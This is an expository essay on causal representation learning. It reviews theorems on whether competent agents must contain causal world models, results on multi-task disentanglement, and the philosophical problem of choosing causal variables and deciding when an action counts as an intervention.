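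If an event has a probability of 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 can misjudge that probability by at most 0.06 under the bound. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must be this accurate if it can pursue goals of depth 901. The bound is too loose to show that an agent has learned about rare events. For a probability of 0.01, it allows the first agent an error of about 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

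Short-sighted agents are another exception. An agent that only tries to reach the right state on its next step has to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely each one is to work. It would make the same choice whether the buttons worked 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 51 and 50 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even rough transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

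They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them satisfied the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

The recovered model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts what will follow an action, but does not show how variables affect each other within a single moment. For example, if turning a crank raises both the lamp and its adjustable table, the transition probabilities are the same whether the table lifts the lamp or the lamp lifts the table. An agent could use the crank perfectly without knowing which lifts which, but it might choose badly if somebody hung the lamp from the ceiling. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to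 new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

### Agents that guess and agents that cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r", and then pressed the button as required, would succeed half of the time without knowing anything about the button. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem suggests. The extension to hidden states is limited, because even an optimal agent may not need the true transition probabilities if the goals concern only what it can observe.

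*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to have low regret only on average across a set of test goals, and treats each choice as a bet. Suppose one option has a 75 per cent chance of success and the other a 25 per cent chance. An agent that succeeds 67.5 per cent of the time, 10 per cent below the best possible rate, must be picking the worse option 15 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can make the worse bet, and its bets reveal what it predicts.

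This argument also applies to agents that see only part of the state. If two histories require different bets, an agent with low regret must distinguish them in memory. For example, an agent that has lifted one of two identical-looking boxes must remember something about that box's weight if later tasks depend on it.

Nayebi notes two limits on what such an agent must know. First, transition probabilities do not settle counterfactual questions, such as whether the food would have come anyway if the agent had not pressed the button. Suppose food appears half of the time with or without a press. The probabilities would be the same whether pressing never changed the outcome or reversed it every time. Second, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

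Nayebi's result on convergence matters most for the question of codes. Under assumptions that exclude superfluous memory, two agents whose regret approaches zero must come to draw the same distinctions relevant to their decisions, but they can encode those distinctions differently as long as an invertible map converts one code into the other. Such a map converts Anna's codes for a ball's size and brightness into Ben's rotated mixtures of them. However, Nayebi also shows that tasks that fall into separate blocks force some modularity in the information an agent holds, so the pressure to separate that information comes from the structure of the tasks.

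### What the theorems leave open

Both original theorems start from variables or states that somebody has already chosen. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows which variables exist and how the utility depends on them, while Richens and colleagues give the agent the full state. An agent with a camera would first have to find such variables or states in its images. Researchers proposed disentanglement to solve this problem, which the theorems don't address.

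The observer also extracts the model from the agent's choices, not from its codes. An agent that mixes its codes but undoes the mixing before it chooses makes the same choices as one with disentangled codes, like the two animals that behave identically. So if one agent meets the conditions of either theorem, the other does too.

So an agent can have a causal model, in the sense of these theorems, without disentangled codes. But it may still have needed them to learn the model. Someone who defends the strongest reading of "necessary" could argue that an agent with entangled codes must have separated the factors while learning and mixed them afterwards. Neither theorem describes how learning proceeds, so they neither support this argument nor rule it out.

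The theorems also set a low standard for having a causal model. Richens and Everitt show that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone with the policy for every shift could calculate the model. A huge table of the best footwear for every mixture would meet this standard, even though no entry represents rain. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model, for planning or for anything else. An explicit model, as Torresan and Baltieri use the term, requires much more, because the agent must represent the intermediate causes separately.

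Richens and Everitt argue that their result justifies causal representation learning, because strong robustness requires a causal representation. This is right if a causal representation is any internal state from which one could work out a causal model. But researchers in that field usually want a representation that gives each causal variable its own code or block of codes, and the theorem does not show that robustness requires this.

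To learn how an agent encodes these factors, we have to examine its internal activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) mentions reports that agents trained without an explicit world model develop what look like internal maps of the spaces they navigate. Richens and Everitt describe a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could decode a representation of the board from the network's activity with a linear rule, and when they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This suggests that competent networks may store the relevant factors in an orderly way even when they aren't explicitly trained to.

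### Many tasks at once

If becoming competent at a task produces separate factors, disentanglement could accompany causal knowledge without being a prerequisite for it. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a theorem that gives some support to this possibility. Their agent receives a series of noisy observations of the same D hidden factors, scrambled by a mixing function that loses no information. It must judge simultaneously whether each of several weighted sums of the factors exceeds a threshold. It answers with probabilities, which the theorem assumes are correct given the observations.

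The agent's internal state must contain the best available estimate of all the factors if three conditions hold: there are at least as many questions as factors, the questions together cover every direction in the space of factors, and the observations contain some noise. If the network turns its internal activity into probabilities with the usual S-shaped function, a linear rule can recover this estimate almost exactly. With many more questions than factors, and questions chosen at random, the directions that represent different factors are also at right angles to each other.

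The proof resembles finding a position on a map from distances to known lines. Suppose an agent must judge whether a ball's size plus its brightness exceeds zero, and whether its size minus its brightness does. The noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the agent has made four observations, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2/√4 = 0.1. If it gives a 97.7 per cent probability that the sum exceeds zero, its estimate is two standard deviations, or 0.2, from the line where the sum is zero. If it gives 84.1 per cent for the difference, its estimate is one standard deviation, or 0.1, from the line where the difference is zero. The estimated size is then (0.2 + 0.1)/√2 = 0.21 and the estimated brightness (0.2 − 0.1)/√2 = 0.07. Without noise, the agent would answer only yes or no, which would show which side of each line the ball was on but not how far away it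 was.

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on tasks of this kind with two factors. They fitted a linear rule to read the factors from the network's activity, using only three quarters of the space of factor values. The rule explained 96 per cent of the variation in the remaining quarter, against 97 per cent when fitted on all four quarters. Networks trained on fewer tasks than factors did badly. Transformers represented the factors at right angles once there were as many tasks as factors, whereas recurrent networks needed many more tasks. Extra noise during training also helped, and could make three tasks work as well as twelve.

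Most units in these networks respond to both factors, so the networks are entangled by the strict definition, in which each factor has its own code. Vafidis and colleagues argue for a looser definition, which allows such units and counts the networks as disentangled. The theorem gives no reason to prefer Anna's codes to Ben's, since any question about a weighted sum of size and brightness is also a question about a weighted sum of Ben's codes. Competence at many tasks produces the arrangement that Uselis and colleagues found sufficient for linear classifiers to generalise, with no preferred set of axes.

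### Forcing one code per factor

A designer can get separate codes from many tasks by restricting the form the codes may take. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, consider factors with a fixed number of categories, such as five colours. They divide the layer before the output into groups of units, and only the most active unit in each group switches on. The result requires as many groups as factors, and as many units in each group as its factor has categories. If the network then solves a sufficiently varied set of tasks perfectly, each group must represent one factor and each unit one category, with only their order left undetermined.

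Two constraints exclude the alternatives. One is the size of each group, since two units cannot represent the sum of the two wall switches, which takes three values. The other is that the output layer can only add up weighted codes. In the garden, two groups of two units could represent rain and surprise (a path that is wet after a dry night or dry after a rainy one), which also determine everything. But no weighted sum of rain and surprise gives wetness, so a network with those codes would fail some of the tasks.

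Gutheil and colleagues trained each of their networks five times, with these results:

| Data | Tasks | Runs that separated every factor |
|---|---|---|
| Five scrambled factors, groups of the right size | 30 | 3 of 5 |
| Five scrambled factors, groups larger than needed | 50 | 4 of 5 |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 50 | 3 of 5 |

On the scrambled factors, every run that solved its tasks perfectly also separated the factors. The other runs on the pictures still recovered 26 and 28 of the 29 categories, although these networks needed an additional penalty to keep the connections to the output sparse. Separate codes made new tasks much easier. On combinations of two categories it had never seen together, a classifier that used separate codes scored 0.987 after 100 examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while one that used the scrambled inputs scored 0.917 after 4,400. This comparison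 does not show that separate codes beat an orderly mixture such as Ben's, because the scrambled inputs were much harder to read than such a mixture.

The groups were built into the network, so competence alone did not produce the separate codes. Gutheil and colleagues note that as the groups grow larger than the factors require, the network starts to encode some factors jointly. An animal's brain might have a similar constraint, since groups of neurons that suppress one another are common in the cortex. But the brain would also need roughly the right number and size of groups.

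Neither study tests causal learning. The networks are trained to classify what they observe, not to predict the effects of changing it, and the main experiments use factors that do not influence one another. If the results carry over to agents that act, they suggest that an agent could become good at many tasks and come to represent the factors in an orderly way as a result, whereas the disentanglement hypothesis proposes the opposite order.

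### Preserving transitions and rewards

An agent that only needs to act well may not need its factors in any particular order or on any particular axes. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument against earlier methods that learn world models from noisy images, which assume that the hidden state splits into independent parts and try to recover each one. Cao and colleagues argue that recovering the state up to an invertible mapping is enough for an optimal policy, and that the parts of a real state are often not independent.

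They replace the requirement to split the state with conditions on what the codes must predict. Let the encoder divide an observation o into a state code u and a noise code v, and let a be the agent's action. The conditions are:

1. **No redundancy.** Any two different states lead to different expected rewards under some policy.
2. **Transition preservation.** The state and the noise evolve separately, and only the state responds to actions: P(next o | o, a) = P(next u | u, a) × P(next v | v).
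3. **Reward preservation.** The state codes before and after an action, together with the action, determine the reward.

If the observation reveals the full state, these conditions guarantee that u matches the true state one to one and contains no noise. But u can mix the factors in any way that loses no information. If a robot watches a ball in front of a moving background, u could consist of Ben's codes, as long as u excludes the background. When observations do not reveal the full state, Cao and colleagues apply the same idea to the agent's beliefs about the state and allow the noise to depend on the state.

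They tested a world model built on these conditions on six simulated control tasks, replacing the plain background with a different driving video in each training episode. IFactor, one of the earlier methods, divides the state according to whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. DreamerV3 is a general-purpose world model with no special treatment of noise. The table gives the average rewards over three runs:

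| Task | Cao and colleagues | IFactor | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 195 | 145 | 167 |
| Cheetah Run | 521 | 248 | 144 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 273 | 135 | 65 |
| Finger Spin | 615 | 566 | 311 |
| Reacher Easy | 71 | 177 | 441 |
| Walker Run | 437 | 69 | 109 |

The new method came first in five of the six tasks, in a comparison that included two other systems designed for noisy images. But much of its advantage came from using a deeper decoder for the state than for the noise. When Cao and colleagues made the two decoders equally deep, the reward in Cheetah Run fell from 521 to 292, and the method would have come first only in Walker Run. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can do well without splitting its state into independent parts, but it doesn't show that leaving the state whole caused the good results.

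The method still has to separate the state from the noise, but this means recovering two blocks instead of many factors. The reward determines what belongs in each block. A robot rewarded for running learns to treat the cars in the background video as noise, and its policy never uses the codes that describe them. If a later task rewarded it for avoiding cars, it would have to learn to treat them as part of the state. Bengio and colleagues anticipated this difficulty.

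## Is there one correct set of causal variables to recover?

In Cao and colleagues' control tasks, the reward determined which parts of a video belonged to the robot's state and which were noise. Most disentanglement research instead treats the factors as fixed in advance, and the test images are usually generated from factors the researchers chose. An agent in the world isn't given these factors. If there are several equally good ways to divide the world into causal variables, telling the agent to "separate the factors" doesn't specify which division it should use.

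Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, says that earlier theorists have worked on it but nobody yet has a complete theory.

### Several descriptions of one system

Total cholesterol is a standard example of a badly chosen variable, because it is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, that have opposite effects on the heart. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives a simplified version with invented numbers, in which each unit of LDL adds 2 to a heart-disease score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. The two vary independently and by equal amounts, so people with one more unit of total cholesterol have, on average, half a unit more of each kind and a score that is 0.5 higher. But the effect of raising a patient's total cholesterol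 by one unit depends on which kind is added. The score would rise by 2 if the extra unit were all LDL and fall by 1 if it were all HDL.

A coarse variable, such as a sum, can also be a good one when the details it leaves out don't change the effect in question. If two taps fill a bath, the total flow is enough to predict how fast the water rises, because a litre from one tap counts as much as a litre from the other. But if one tap runs hot and the other cold, the total flow does not predict the temperature.

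One system can have valid causal models at several levels of detail. A plumber could describe a bath by the total flow of water into it, by the flow from each tap or, in principle, by the motion of every water molecule, and all three models could correctly predict when the bath will overflow. The more detailed models answer more questions, but that does not make their variables the only real ones.

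Rival descriptions can also exist at the same level of detail. *Green and grue causal variables* extends a result by Peter Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that there is no "correct" set. The title alludes to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" as contrived as we find "grue".

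The lamp on its adjustable table allows two such descriptions. One agent might use the height of the table and the height of the lamp, in which case the table's height affects the lamp's. Another might use the table's height and the gap between table and lamp (normally the length of the stem), neither of which affects the other.

Interventions do not obviously settle which agent is right, because each agent's variables make a different intervention look simple. If somebody hangs the lamp from the ceiling, the agent that uses the two heights sees a clean change to one mechanism. The agent that uses the gap sees a new link, because the gap now shrinks whenever the table rises. If somebody fits a longer stem, the agent that uses the gap sees only a new value for it, while the other agent sees a change in how the lamp's height depends on the table's.

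The definition of disentanglement doesn't determine which set of variables is correct either. Codes for the table's height and the gap are disentangled if those are the factors, but entangled if the factors are the two heights, because the gap depends on both.

### Starting from actions

Cohen's solution is to start with what an agent can do and bring in variables later. An action is a function do(a) that maps each possible state of the world to the state that results when the agent carries out a. Actions here are skills, which may take many steps, rather than single motor commands, because a small turn of one joint is rarely a meaningful intervention. Once the agent has acted, a process runs without further interference and produces an outcome.

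The running example is a robot that plays with dominoes using an arm and a camera. It can place a domino, take one away, put a barrier between two, or choose which domino to push and in which direction. The process is to push the chosen domino and wait for everything to fall.

The robot cannot keep track of every physical detail, so it uses a description x that turns each full state of the world w into a simpler one. It also has a model of how its actions change the simpler states. The model is grounded if acting and then describing gives the same result as describing and then acting:

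x(do(a)(w)) = do_model(a)(x(w)) for every state w and every action a

On the left, the robot acts and then describes what it sees. On the right, it describes the original scene and works out the effect of the action in its model. The same must hold for the process, so a description of the scene after the dominoes fall must match the prediction made from the original description. This resembles the condition f(g·w) = g·f(w) in the definition of disentanglement by symmetries, except that the actions need not be reversible. Cohen points out that existing causal frameworks do not represent actions in the underlying world, so within them one can state what makes a model accurate only in ordinary language.

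Under this condition, whether a description is good enough depends on the robot's skills. Suppose the robot always pushes the first domino in a row of three. Its description has a single code, which is 1 if the row is complete and 0 if any domino is missing. This description is good enough if the robot's only skill is taking dominoes away, because taking one away always sets the code to 0, and the last domino falls exactly when the code is 1.

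Now the robot learns to put the middle domino back. The code should change from 0 to 1 if only that domino was missing, but stay at 0 if the last domino was missing too. The code was 0 in both cases, so no rule that updates it from its old value alone can be right in both. With its new skill, the robot needs to represent which dominoes are missing, even though nothing about the dominoes has changed.

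Cohen then splits the outcome into variables, such as the final state of each domino, and defines a mechanism as a rule for predicting one variable from others that keeps working when the agent acts differently. If the robot always starts from exactly the same row, the final state of each domino determines that of every other, including those before it, but this fixed relation is not enough to make a mechanism. The rule that a domino falls when its immediate predecessor falls qualifies because it still holds after the robot removes dominoes elsewhere in the row, although it fails if the robot puts a barrier between the two. An intervention is "surgical" if it disables exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one.

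An agent therefore has to learn intervention skills as well as variables. If a robot knocks over neighbouring dominoes whenever it picks one up, it cannot intervene on that domino alone, even if its representation encodes each domino separately. The skills and the representation have to match, so that the agent can change one variable without directly changing the others. Research on causal representation learning has mostly studied only the representation.

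Cohen adds that, strictly speaking, mechanisms change in the agent's model and not in the underlying world, whose states are not made of variables. Cohen compares variables to the coordinates physicists use to describe a system, which are usually not intrinsic to it. Even the dominoes have no single causal graph, since pushing the row from the other end reverses the arrows.

The paper is a sketch that contains no learning algorithm and mostly leaves uncertainty aside. A robot with an unreliable grip would never satisfy the equation exactly. But the paper defines what it means for a causal model to be right without comparing it to a list of true factors.

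### Combinations that cannot occur

Separate variables often cannot take every combination of values. For example, two dominoes cannot stand in the same position on a table, although either could stand there alone. Suppose again that the robot has three dominoes in a row, which may have barriers between them, and that it may or may not push the first. There are eight combinations of standing and fallen dominoes, but only four can occur here: none fallen, only the first, the first two, or all three.

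Understanding the dominoes includes knowing which combinations are missing. An agent that knows this can infer from seeing the third domino on its side that the other two have fallen. Placing a barrier between the second and third dominoes before the process starts leaves only three possible outcomes, all with the third domino standing, so the barrier works as an intervention that fixes the third domino's state.

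Cohen argues from this that a common test of disentanglement is a bad one when some variables cause others. The test is whether researchers can recombine a representation's codes, for example by taking the hairstyle from one photograph and the facial expression from another. It is fair for hair and expressions, because neither causes the other and any hairstyle can go with any expression. With the dominoes, however, taking the first two codes from one picture and the third from another could produce a fallen domino behind one that is still standing. The variational autoencoder has the same problem, since its usual prior encourages codes to fill the whole space, while a good representation of causally related variables should leave parts of that space empty.

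This complicates the argument that disentangled codes help an agent with new combinations. An agent should be ready for a blue rubber ball even if it has never seen one, but if it has never seen the third domino fall while the second stood, it should conclude that this does not happen. The agent cannot distinguish rare combinations from impossible ones using separate codes alone. It needs to know the mechanisms, or at least have the chance to try to produce the combination.

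The problem of choosing variables returns when some combinations of values are impossible. For a fixed amount of gas, any two of temperature, pressure and volume determine the third, so most combinations of the three cannot occur. The theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes that every combination has a positive density, so it does not apply to an agent that uses all three as factors. The agent could leave one out, but the physics does not determine which. The best choice depends on what the agent can do. Heating the gas in a rigid tank raises its pressure, while heating it under a freely moving piston increases its volume.

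### When does an action count as an intervention?

Cohen's account relies on actions, but causal models contain interventions, which are operations on a mathematical object. Jørgensen and colleagues ask what connects actions to interventions, and introduce the question with a dialogue.

Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, but does not know which affects the other. Both average 0. A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. These figures match those for the table and the lamp, so A can be the height of the table and B the height of the lamp, each measured from its average. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and proposes a test. If she is right and Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A should vary as before, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

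Omar tries three times:

1. He disturbs both. A now averages 2 and B still averages 0, with larger variances than before. Sofia objects that B is not fixed at 5.
2. He fixes both, with B at 5 and A at 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well.
3. He fixes B at 5, and A varies as before. Sofia declares that this confirms her prediction.

Sofia accepted an attempt as the right intervention only when the results matched her model. Someone who believed that B causes A could do the same. That model predicts that when B is 5, A will average 2.5 with a variance of 0.5. Shown Omar's third result, this person could say that Omar must have interfered with A too, and ask him to try again.

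Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish actions in the world from interventions in the model. An interpretation is a rule for which actions count as which interventions. A model is interventionally valid under a given interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention has the results the model predicts for it. Sofia counts an action as an intervention exactly when its results match the prediction. Under this rule, every model that fits the ordinary observations is valid, including models with opposite arrows, and no experiment can refute any of them.

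The circular rule is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that each sound reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
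- An action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the causal graph rules out.

They prove that, for actions that change something, only the circular rule meets all four requirements. In outline, suppose an action creates no forbidden dependencies. Then some intervention in the model, perhaps one that replaces every mechanism, predicts the action's results exactly. By the first requirement, the action counts as that intervention. By the second, any other intervention it counts as must predict the same results, and by the third, this holds whichever interventions are being considered. So the action only ever counts as interventions that predict its results correctly.

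An interpretation that allows a model to fail must therefore give something up. One option is to accept only hard interventions, and to treat a variable as untouched if it still depends on its causes. Another is to count any action that gives a variable a stated new distribution as an intervention on that variable, whatever else the action does. Applying these rules to Omar's three attempts gives the following results:

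| Rule | Model | Both disturbed | Both fixed | Only B fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | A causes B | fits | fits | fits |
| Circular | B causes A | fits | fits | fits |
| Hard interventions only | A causes B | fails | fits | fits |
| Hard interventions only | B causes A | fails | fits | fits |
| Any action that sets a variable | A causes B | fails | fails | fits |
| Any action that sets a variable | B causes A | fails | fails | fails |

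When Omar disturbed both quantities, for example, B still varied with A, so B counts as untouched under the rule about hard interventions. Sofia's model then predicts that B, like A, will average 2. B averaged 0, so the model fails.

By common sense, Omar's first two attempts were mistakes and the third supports Sofia, but neither rule gives that result. If only hard interventions count, the two models do equally well. If any action that sets a variable counts, Sofia's model fails because Omar was clumsy. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that under this permissive rule, a sensible set of variables can have no valid model when the agent has many possible actions.

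They also consider counting only the simplest action that achieves a given change. Suppose that, to find out how smoking affects the heart, a study pays people to smoke a packet of cigarettes, and the participants take up vigorous exercise to compensate. We would not accept this as an intervention on smoking alone, plausibly because the exercise is an unnecessary addition. Similarly, if fixing B alone is simpler than fixing both, only Omar's third attempt counts as setting B to 5. This rule comes closest to common sense, but it requires a measure of how complex an action is, which has to come from outside the causal model.

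In established sciences, experimental protocols and shared habits usually prevent arguments like Omar and Sofia's. An agent that invents its own variables from pixels has no shared habits to rely on.

### Six positions on two sides

In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, whether a causal model is right depends on the measure of complexity. A figure can walk to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Each position has a reward of +1 or −1.

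| Position | Side | Reward | Steps from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | +1 | 3 |
| 2 | Left | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | Left | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | Right | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | Right | +1 | 2 |
| 6 | Right | −1 | 3 |

Normally the figure picks one of the six positions at random. An observer who records only the side and the reward finds that the reward is +1 with probability 2/3 on the left and 1/3 on the right. The obvious causal model is that the side affects the reward, so going left should bring +1 with probability 2/3.

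Whether this is correct depends on how the figure goes left. The reward is always +1 if it always walks to position 1, and always −1 if it always walks to position 2. Both actions put the figure on the left, and neither gives a probability of 2/3. The model is therefore invalid under the rule that counts any action that sets a variable.

Suppose only the simplest action counts, and an action is simpler the less it specifies about the final position. Jørgensen and colleagues measure simplicity by entropy, which is highest when the figure is equally likely to end up in any of the permitted positions. The simplest way to go left is to choose among positions 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. This gives +1 with probability 2/3, so the model is valid.

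If the simplest action is instead the one with the fewest steps, the simplest way to go left is to walk to position 2, where the reward is always −1, but the model predicted −1 with probability 1/3. The simplest way to go right is to walk to position 5, where the reward is always +1. A figure that takes the shortest route should therefore go right, although left is the better choice according to the model.

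The side is a clear, disentangled variable that is easy to observe and that a single code could represent perfectly. Its problem is that, like total cholesterol, it groups together states with different effects. But it is a good causal variable for a figure that wanders and a misleading one for a figure that hurries, so its quality depends on the figure's behavior as well as on the world.

### Recovering the variables is not enough

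Jørgensen and colleagues show that an agent can be wrong about its own actions even when an identifiability theorem guarantees that it finds the variables behind its data. In their example, raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5 on average. The agent learns from ordinary data and from data collected under two interventions. One raises the average of A by 1, and the other removes A's effect on B and gives B an average of 1. The mixing is linear, so Squires and colleagues' theorem applies, and the agent recovers A, B and the arrow between them, up to order and scale.

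The agent then meets a new action that raises the averages of both A and B by 1. The action changes A exactly as the earlier intervention on A did. Under both of the rules that let Sofia's model fail, it therefore counts as that intervention, and the model predicts a rise of 0.5 in B, half the true figure. The theorem holds for the data the agent learned from, but it does not cover actions outside those data. Guaranteeing correct predictions requires assumptions about everything the agent might do.

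Jørgensen and colleagues define a causal representation by its performance. A representation is causal, relative to an interpretation and a set of interventions, if there is an interventionally valid model of it. The definition does not refer to true factors, and many representations of the same system can satisfy it.

Sets of causal variables can differ in their level of detail. Suppose an agent can open either tap of a bath or both at once, and any action that sets a variable counts as an intervention on it. Opening both taps then counts as an intervention on the first tap. A model with a variable for each tap wrongly predicts that this intervention leaves the second tap unchanged, so the model is invalid. A coarser model with only the total flow is valid, but a stricter rule about what counts as an intervention would make the finer model valid.

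Not every representation is causal in this sense, either. Under the same rule, total cholesterol and heart disease have no valid model, because the predictions are wrong whichever one is treated as the cause. A representation with a single code that is always 0 passes trivially, because it leaves nothing to predict. Validity therefore cannot be the only aim. An agent would also want, for example, to keep most of the information in its observations or to have variables it can intervene on.

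Jørgensen and colleagues argue that looking at a more detailed level doesn't settle what counts as an intervention at a coarse one. If an action counts as an intervention on the total flow because it counts as an intervention on the taps, we still have to ask what counts as an intervention on the taps. They allow an exception for artificial neural networks, which, unlike taps, tables and hearts, have a bottom level where a researcher can set the activity of a single unit directly and there is no doubt about what has changed.

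### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the identifiability theorems can fairly say that the theorems recover the factors only up to an equivalence class, for example up to order and scale, so a unique representation was never guaranteed. Jørgensen and colleagues agree that changes of order and scale are harmless when each possible action affects one mechanism. Every reordered or rescaled version then has a valid model too, and there is no reason to single one out as the true version.

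But this class is narrow. It includes the table's height in centimetres and in inches, but not the gap in place of the lamp's height, or the total flow in place of the two taps. An assumption about the interventions in the data excludes these alternatives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem identifies the variables on which the available interventions are clean. These are the two heights if the interventions include hanging the lamp from the ceiling, or the table's height and the gap if the data instead contain hard interventions on those two variables.

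That suggests a better reply, that the actions available to an agent can determine which variables matter. An agent that can lift lamps has reason to represent their height, while one that can only change stems has reason to represent the gap. Once the actions are given, whether a description passes Cohen's test is a fact about the world, so the choice of variables is not a matter of taste.

Dominik Janzing and Sergio Hernan Garrido Mejia developed a similar idea in 2024. As Jørgensen and colleagues report it, a causal graph is valid relative to a set of elementary actions if each action changes exactly one mechanism and every mechanism can be changed by at least one action. Jørgensen and colleagues find the second condition too strict. A doctor may be able to change a patient's treatment but not the patient's background or the way the body responds. A model of all three can still correctly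 predict what changing the treatment will do.

If an agent chooses its variables by its repertoire of actions, it may have to revise them throughout its life, because repertoires grow, as when the robot learned to put dominoes back. It also has to learn something about what its actions do before it can tell which variables they change cleanly. Some repertoires leave the choice between descriptions open. For example, an agent that can both hang the lamp and change its stem has a clean action for each description. It could keep codes for the table, the lamp and the gap, but then most combinations of their values would be impossible. *Green and grue causal variables* also examines how far possible interventions, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help select among sets of variables.

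In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues defend identifiability by giving up the idea of true factors. They argue that identifiability concerns what structure an agent can recover, not what entities exist, so the "ground-truth" variables in a theorem are only a formal way to state which distinctions are recoverable. In support, they note that one can define independent component analysis without hidden sources, as a search for combinations of measurements that are as independent of each other as possible.

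Joshi and colleagues compare representations to coordinate systems. One can describe the same geometry by horizontal and vertical position or by distance and angle, and neither description is the real one. They connect this with the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, something an environment makes possible for a particular agent, as a branch gives a bird, but not a horse, a place to perch. Two representations that behave identically under every interaction open to the agent are equivalent for its purposes.

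This means the theorems no longer need a doubtful assumption about the world, and their proofs still hold. But this also weakens the case for separate codes. A point's horizontal position depends on both its distance from the origin and its angle, so codes that are disentangled in one coordinate system are entangled in the other. If only the shared structure matters, Ben's rotated codes for a ball's size and brightness are as good as Anna's, as long as his rules for what each action does are rotated to match.

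Joshi and colleagues still consider an individual code meaningful if it stands for a stable change that the agent can reproduce. Whether that favours Anna's codes or Ben's depends, as before, on which controls the ball has. But Joshi and colleagues propose judging a representation by which questions about interventions it can answer, instead of by whether each code lines up with a factor, and Ben could pass that test whatever the controls.
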